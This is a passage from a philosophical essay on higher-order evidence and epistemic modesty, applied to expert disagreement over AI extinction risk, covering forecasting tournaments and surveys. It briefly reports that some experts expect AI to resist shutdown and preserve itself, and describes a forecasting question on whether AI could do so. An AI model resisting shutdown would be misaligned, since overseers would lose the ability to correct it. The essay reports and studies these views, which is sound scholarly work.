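Here Cr is your credence, Pr is the rational credence, and the vertical bar means "given that". So your credence in rain, given that the rational credence in rain is 0.8, should be 0.8. If you are unsure which credence is rational, yours should equal the average of the candidates, weighted by how likely you think each is to be rational. In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper gives the example of someone who thinks 60% and 80% are equally likely to be rational and should therefore be 70% confident. The principle also seems to give the right result for the pilot. If her gauges are equally likely to support 0.99 and 0.01, her credence should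 be 0.5.

A clock with no markings causes trouble for it. Chloe is looking at such a clock, whose only hand jumps from minute to minute, and she can't see exactly where it points. Suppose the rational response to what she sees is a credence of 0.5 in the true minute and 0.25 in the minute on either side, and that Chloe knows this. The hand is at 20, so she rationally has a credence of 0.5 in "20". Now she asks what her credence in "20" should be. If the hand is at 20, it should be 0.5, but if the hand is at 19 or 21, it should be only 0.25. Her estimate of the rational credence is therefore

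0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375.

She has made no mistake in holding a credence of 0.5, even though her best estimate of the rational credence is 0.375. Her position sounds akratic because she is certain that 0.5 is not too low and thinks it may well be too high.

The problem is not limited to clocks. Skipper presents Elga's argument that Rational Reflection rules out all rational uncertainty about which credences are rational. Suppose P is any complete set of credences that you think might be the rational one. Given that P is rational, you should be certain that P is rational. But Rational Reflection requires you, given that P is rational, to have the same credences as P. So P must itself include certainty that P is rational. The principle was meant to govern the pilot's doubts about what her evidence supports, but it implies that she could not rationally have had them. Skipper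 accepts this consequence, and argues that people can be certain about what is rational and still take higher-order evidence seriously.

Elga himself revises the principle. He compares rational credences to the opinions of an expert who may not know that she is the expert. If you learn that she is, you know something she doesn't, so you should adopt the opinion she would have if she knew it too. This is New Rational Reflection:

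Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal)

Pr now stands for a whole set of credences, and "ideal" means perfectly rational in your situation. In Chloe's case, a given set is ideal only when the hand is at one particular minute. For example, the credences centred on 19 give "20" a credence of 0.25. Given that these credences are ideal, the hand must be at 19, so the credence in "20" falls to 0.

| Position of the hand | Chloe's credence in that position | Ideal credence in "20" | Ideal credence in "20", given that it is ideal |
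|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Chloe's own credence in "20" is also 0, 1 and 0 given the three possibilities respectively, so she satisfies the new principle, and the average in the last column matches her overall credence of 0.5.

Unlike Chloe, Sam should follow his estimate of the rational credence. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the clues make 0.9 or 0.3 the ideal credence in Lucy's guilt. If he learned that 0.3 was ideal, he would learn something about the clues but nothing further about who took the jewels, so his credence should then be 0.3. For now it should be 0.6, and staying at 0.9 violates the new principle as well as the old one. Chloe can ignore her estimate because a low rational credence in "20" would itself reveal where the hand is. Christensen argues more generally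 in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that akrasia is sometimes rational, and that typical cases are irrational for some reason other than being akratic.

Skipper reports that Kevin Dorst has shown that New Rational Reflection permits some rather blatant akrasia. Christensen objects that the principle makes people defer to theories of rationality that they should ignore. For example, you might give a little credence to the theory that the rational beliefs are the ones that make you happy. If the theory is true, those beliefs are rational, but that is no reason to think they are accurate. Christensen would rather people aim for beliefs they expect to be accurate.

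### Why conditionalization favours staying confident

Aiming at accuracy seems at first to count against defeat. On the ground, the pilot's credence that she will have enough fuel, given the readings she will later see, is 0.99. It is still 0.99 given both those readings and the fact that she will be hypoxic. So if she conditionalizes on both in the air, her credence stays at 0.99.

Ordinary undercutting works differently. Suppose your credence that a wall next door is red is 0.5. Your conditional credence that it is red is high given that it will look red to you, but 0.5 given that it will look red and your colour vision is no better than chance. After you learn both facts, conditionalization puts your credence at 0.5. The wall's appearance is evidence of its colour only if your colour vision is reliable, whereas the gauge readings support the pilot's conclusion whether or not she can do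 the sum.

Many philosophers defend conditionalization by asking which plan for responding to evidence has the highest expected accuracy, judged in advance. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, shows that this approach normally supports ignoring higher-order evidence. The pilot on the ground would plan to believe whatever the gauges support, hypoxic or not. But you can assess a plan either by how well things would go if you carried it out perfectly, or by how well they would go if you made the plan and then did whatever you would in fact do. If someone has to leave home at 10:30 and always runs half an hour late, the best plan to carry out perfectly is leaving at 10:30, but she should plan to leave at 10.

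We can see the difference by scoring the pilot's credence with its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, so that lower scores are better. Suppose the gauges support one answer to degree 0.99, and she plans to put 0.99 on whichever answer they support. If she reasons perfectly, her expected score is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.01.

If she reasons at chance, half the time she puts 0.99 on the wrong answer, which has an expected score of about 0.97. Her overall expected score is about 0.49. If she plans to stay at 0.5, she scores 0.25 however she reasons. So the plan to adopt 0.99 is best if she follows it correctly, but if she will be reasoning at chance, she does better by planning to stay at 0.5.

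If there is an even chance that she is impaired, the two plans tie at 0.25. A credence of 0.745, the probability that her answer is true, would do better, scoring about 0.19. This is close to Christensen's advice to treat yourself as a measuring device, though here it follows from considerations of accuracy alone.

Schoenfield had already argued that people who accept conciliatory views can't define rational credences as those of the best plan to follow. Horowitz raises two objections to defining them instead as those of the best plan to make. First, the plan that would most improve the pilot's accuracy might be to eat a sandwich before reasoning, but skipping lunch isn't irrational in the relevant sense. Second, the best plan to make may vary from person to person. If planning to doubt herself makes a pilot so anxious that she misreads her gauges, she might do better to plan never to doubt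 herself. The approach therefore gives no general reason to respond to higher-order evidence.

### Treating your reasoning as an instrument

Since conditionalization copes with faulty eyes, it might cope with faulty reasoning if we treated reasoning as an instrument too. Suppose a thermometer-like device reports that some proposition is true. If your credence was p, and the device is right with probability r whether the proposition is true or false, your new credence should be

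pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If the device is no better than chance, r is 0.5 and the formula gives p, so you return to your starting credence, whether that was 0.5 or 0.8. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield asks whether the pilot could treat her own judgement this way.

The pilot would start with a credence of 0.5 that the readings support "enough fuel" rather than "not enough". She judges that they support "enough", treats that judgement as evidence, and becomes more confident that they do. Under a principle much like New Rational Reflection, her credence that she has enough fuel rises to match. Then she hears about the hypoxia, learns that her judgement is no better than chance, and returns to 0.5 on both questions, having conditionalized throughout.

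The story is inconsistent from the start. If the pilot is rational to start out evenly divided about what the readings support, the linking principle makes her credence in having enough fuel, given the readings, 0.5 as well. The readings by themselves then support neither answer, although the example assumed that they strongly support one. Suppose we drop that assumption and say that only the readings together with her judgement support "enough". Her judgement was that the readings by themselves support "enough", and if she has followed the argument, she knows they don't. Her credence in that claim should then be near zero instead of 0.5, and it is hard to see how she could judge it true. Schoenfield's diagnosis is that rationality can't be both what the instrument measures and the standard for using it.

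Schoenfield would keep the instrument but drop the idea that the pilot is uncertain about what is rational. If you gave the pilot five seconds before the flight to say what certain readings would show, she would not know, but with unlimited time to reflect she would be confident. In setting her instantaneous credence, she can treat the result of her reflection as an expert's report, and stop trusting it when she hears about the hypoxia. She is uncertain about her own considered opinion, which is a matter of psychology.

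Her reflective credence also drops during the flight, because no amount of thinking at that altitude will convince her, but it doesn't drop by conditionalization. Schoenfield compares it to a credence defined as whatever you would believe after reading every piece of paper within reach. That credence would change if someone moved the newspaper, even though you had learned nothing. Schoenfield presents her account as a sketch of what she does when she gives up a belief, not as a theory of ideal rationality. The account fits a diner who has to do a sum before she has an opinion. It is harder to apply to Christensen's flawless reasoner if, like the ideal agent of Bayesian theory, she has worked everything out in advance, because her instantaneous and reflective credences would already agree.

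## Deference and independent judgement in the dispute over AI risk

You can check your reasoning by comparing it with other people's. The rationalists, who try to correct biases in their own thinking, and the effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, both write a great deal about AI risk. Both communities have argued for years about how much weight such comparisons deserve. They use "epistemic modesty" to mean the policy of treating your own opinion as one among those of equally qualified people. Your "inside view" is the opinion you reach from your own understanding of the arguments, before deferring to anyone.

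### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), imagines two equally good judges who have told each other everything they know about a tree. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, who knows only these figures and that the two are equally reliable, should settle on 0.6. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since neither has better grounds than Oliver for favouring one of them. Adam may still find the shape of the leaves convincing, but his 0.8 already reflects that, so he would be counting it twice if he raised his credence again because of it. Lewis's rule is to believe what experts agree on and, where they disagree, to have little confidence in any answer, however good one side's arguments seem.

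Lewis still wants people to form their own opinions. He distinguishes your credence "by my lights" from your credence "all things considered", which for Adam would be 0.8 and 0.6. The distinction matters when people report their opinions. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and reports only the new figure, while Adam sticks to 0.8. Charlie, whose own estimate is 0.4, averages the three figures and gets 0.6. This is higher than the average of their three "by my lights" credences, 0.53, because Beatrice's figure was already an average of her view and Adam's. Claire Zabel, commenting on the essay, recommends stating both credences.

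Mistaking copied answers for independent ones can mislead you much more in a larger group. Suppose ten judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and you start at even odds. If they judge independently and all say yes, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises them to about 58 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If nine of them simply copied the first, you have heard only one opinion, and your probability should be 60%. Both panels are unanimous, so you can't tell them apart unless the judges report their inside views.

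Individuals can still be tempted to defer. Another commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining a private estimate with the average so far. Individual guesses were generally most accurate when they were based about 78% on the average and 22% on the private estimate, but the more members deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The simulation is unpublished, and its figures depend on its assumptions.

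### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a founder of the rationalist community, argues against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He holds that an outsider may sometimes conclude that an institution such as the Bank of Japan is making a mistake, as long as they check such conclusions against events.

A critic who favors epistemic modesty will reply that cranks also think their methods are excellent, so you should expect to be only as reliable as the average person who thinks that. Yudkowsky compares this to dreaming, since dreamers usually believe they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, the critic's rule implies that you should now assign a one-third probability to being asleep. He thinks this is absurd because it ignores everything that distinguishes your present experience from a dream.

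Dreaming is a poor comparison for Christensen's drugged coffee, since people immune to the drug feel the same as people affected by it. But Yudkowsky is right that a sensible rule must let you use more specific information about yourself. Independence allows this, since you can cite your training or your record on other questions. His objection therefore defeats only a crude form of modesty. The remaining dispute is partly about how often people who reject expert opinion turn out to be right, and neither Yudkowsky nor Lewis offers a systematic count. Lewis's impression is that even the best contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they beat chance. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others.

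In practice they are closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky became reluctant to disagree with his colleague Anna Salamon after she turned out to be right in a long dispute about how to teach reasoning. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he warns that careless readers will find broken institutions wherever they look, and might even dismiss what physicists know about the Higgs boson.

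### When Bayesians must agree

Both men discuss a theorem that seems to favour modesty. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current credences in some event are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that both people conditionalize, learn only truths and always know what they know, and that all of this is common knowledge.

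The proof takes P to be the strongest proposition that is common knowledge between the two people. P covers several bodies of evidence that the first person might have. Because it is common knowledge that her credence in the event is q₁, her credence would be q₁ on every one of them. The prior probability of the event given P is a weighted average of these credences, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning about the second person, whose credence is q₂, shows that this probability is q₂. Since they share a prior, q₁ = q₂.

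Aumann illustrates the result with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people at first think every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knew how many tosses the other had made, one exchange might not be enough, but they would eventually agree if they kept announcing their revised credences. Aaronson shows in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people can very probably bring their credences within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a gap of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 bits.

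Reaching agreement in this way is different from compromising. In an example Lewis borrows from Hal Finney, two coins have both landed heads. You have seen one and a colleague has seen the other. You each say there is a 50% chance that both are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%, so you both move to 100%, whereas averaging would have left you at 50%.

If people go on disagreeing after a long and honest discussion, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false of them. They may have started from different priors, or one of them may have reasoned badly. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. They can't work out who is biased from the theorem, so it doesn't settle how far either of them should change their view.

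### What the forecasters did

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, often called p(doom), vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that led to modern AI. People who give such figures don't always have the same event or deadline in mind, so some of the spread may come from estimating different things.

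The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament with more exact questions. Its 169 participants made forecasts in four stages, with incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who had good records on short-term questions. According to the Longterm Wiki, which summarises the institute's reports, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The gap between the two groups hardly narrowed over months of debate.

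The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an eight-week project involving 22 people, 11 sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. Participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the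 release of GPT-4. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, these medians don't show what experts in general thought.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and resist being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which is the kind of higher-order evidence conciliationists care about. The groups were much closer on a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the remaining dispute was about starting assumptions.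 The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. It found no overall difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%.

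You can use this result without judging any argument about extinction, so Independence allows it to count against the superforecasters. How much it counts is harder to say, because the AI questions all depend on how fast the field moves, and several bad forecasts may come from one mistake. The risk also depends on how likely catastrophe is if AI does become very capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic gave a 10% chance to AI far surpassing humans this century and a 1% chance to catastrophe if it did, for a total risk of 0.1%. Raising the first figure to 90% would raise the total to only 0.9%.

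### Who counts as a peer

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about 10% of those he emailed. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Field also cites the AI Impacts project's survey of thousands of researchers, roughly 40% of whom put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

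Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

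Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data give this only weak support. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage on the subject, their opinions barely changed. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme he belonged to.

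A pessimist can think sceptics less qualified because many have never studied the main arguments, and a sceptic can think the same of the safety researchers because they knew somewhat less about machine learning. Cocchiaro and Trpin argue in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement* that scientific peers need only have roughly the same abilities and evidence, and that publications and grants are a fair guide to whether they do. LeCun and Hinton are peers in machine learning by that standard. But whether AI will destroy humanity also depends on politics, economics and security, and awards for machine learning are weak evidence of good judgement on those subjects.

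Elga's point about Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most questions connected with it, also applies to the dispute over AI risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe likely often also believes that advanced AI will have goals of its own, that nobody will be able to switch it off, and that long theoretical arguments are a good guide to the future. If you set aside your opinions on all these questions, you have little left to help you judge who is reliable. Vavova and Christensen point out that what you should do then depends on how you read Independence. On a strict reading, you must become less confident unless you have good independent reason to trust yourself, while on a lenient reading you must do so only if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken.

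A sceptic might put the risk at 0.1% and a pessimist at 95%. Under the strict reading, both must give up much of their confidence because neither can justify it on neutral grounds. They need not move to 50%, since that is not a neutral estimate for an unprecedented event. The strict reading would also undermine most people's moral and religious convictions, which Vavova and Christensen regard as a reason to prefer the lenient reading.

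On the lenient reading, both the sceptic and the pessimist can keep their views until they have independent evidence of a mistake. The sceptic has such evidence if she badly underestimated recent progress in AI, and the pessimist has it if he learned his views in a small circle whose members learned them from one another. Both also know that confident experts have given wildly different answers, so they can tell without assessing any arguments that many of those experts must be badly wrong. Even the lenient reading therefore gives them some reason to move away from the extremes.

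In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares instead treat the division among experts as a sign that the field is immature, and say readers should assess the arguments for themselves. They say that nearly all Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. If physicists had been producing larger and larger explosions while still arguing about how they worked, they argue, the disagreement would not have been reassuring.

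This is a good reason not to treat a divided field as evidence of safety. It is a much weaker reason to be nearly certain of disaster, since immature fields produce bad predictions of every kind. Readers who follow the advice will also each form their own inside view, and most have no reason to think it better than the views of experts who have read the same arguments.

### Ten per cent or 1.6 per cent

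Someone who gives both camps equal weight still needs a rule for combining their estimates. If the concerned group's estimate is 20% and the sceptics' is 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 10%. Another rule is to use the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds here are 0.25 and about 0.001, so their geometric mean is about 0.016, which gives a probability of about 1.6%.

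The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean should depend on why you think the two groups differ. If you think one group understands the situation and the other doesn't, but you have no idea which, then the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, and your own probability should be about 10%. If you think both are making errors of similar size in estimating the same thing, and that people tend to be wrong by some factor in the odds, the geometric mean makes more sense.

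The geometric mean also has the advantage of giving the same result whether you combine the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. If both groups learned something that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by ten, it would give about 14% either way. Simple averaging would give about 53% if you combined the estimates first, but 36% if each group updated first. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would have fallen to about 0.16%, while the average would have stayed at 10%. Few people can tell whether their credence in an unprecedented event should be one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Lewis expects any better rule than straight averaging to give much the same results, but for estimates this far apart the choice of rule makes a sixfold difference.

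### Deciding before the experts agree

Whether that difference matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth and cost 0.1% of the value a catastrophe would destroy. It is worth paying for if the risk is above 1%, so both combined estimates support it. If it cost five times as much, the risk would have to exceed 5%, and the decision would depend on which of the two rules was used. People with very different estimates can therefore still agree on cheap precautions. Several sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought their own figures worryingly high. One called 1% a high risk, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

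What to work on is a separate question from what to believe. Cocchiaro and Trpin think conciliation is usually best when no further evidence is coming, but that scientists who can still investigate often do better to stand firm, so that the field doesn't settle on a false theory too early. Lewis's two credences allow for this. He cites the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but says that if he were made dictator he should carry out the policy that most economists favour. An AI researcher could likewise spend years studying a danger that most of her colleagues dismiss, even if she thinks they are probably right.

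Policymakers could also wait for the experts to agree. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares AI with climate change. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. The author defends the caution that makes science slow, because looser standards would let bad science into policy along with good forecasts. But policymakers may not have eighty years to wait on AI. When researchers tried to repeat a study of whether AI tools speed up programmers, using tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. The author still hopes for enough agreement to support serious technical standards. Experts might only need to agree on what AI systems can do and how they behave when tested, which is easier to check than a probability of extinction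 by 2100.
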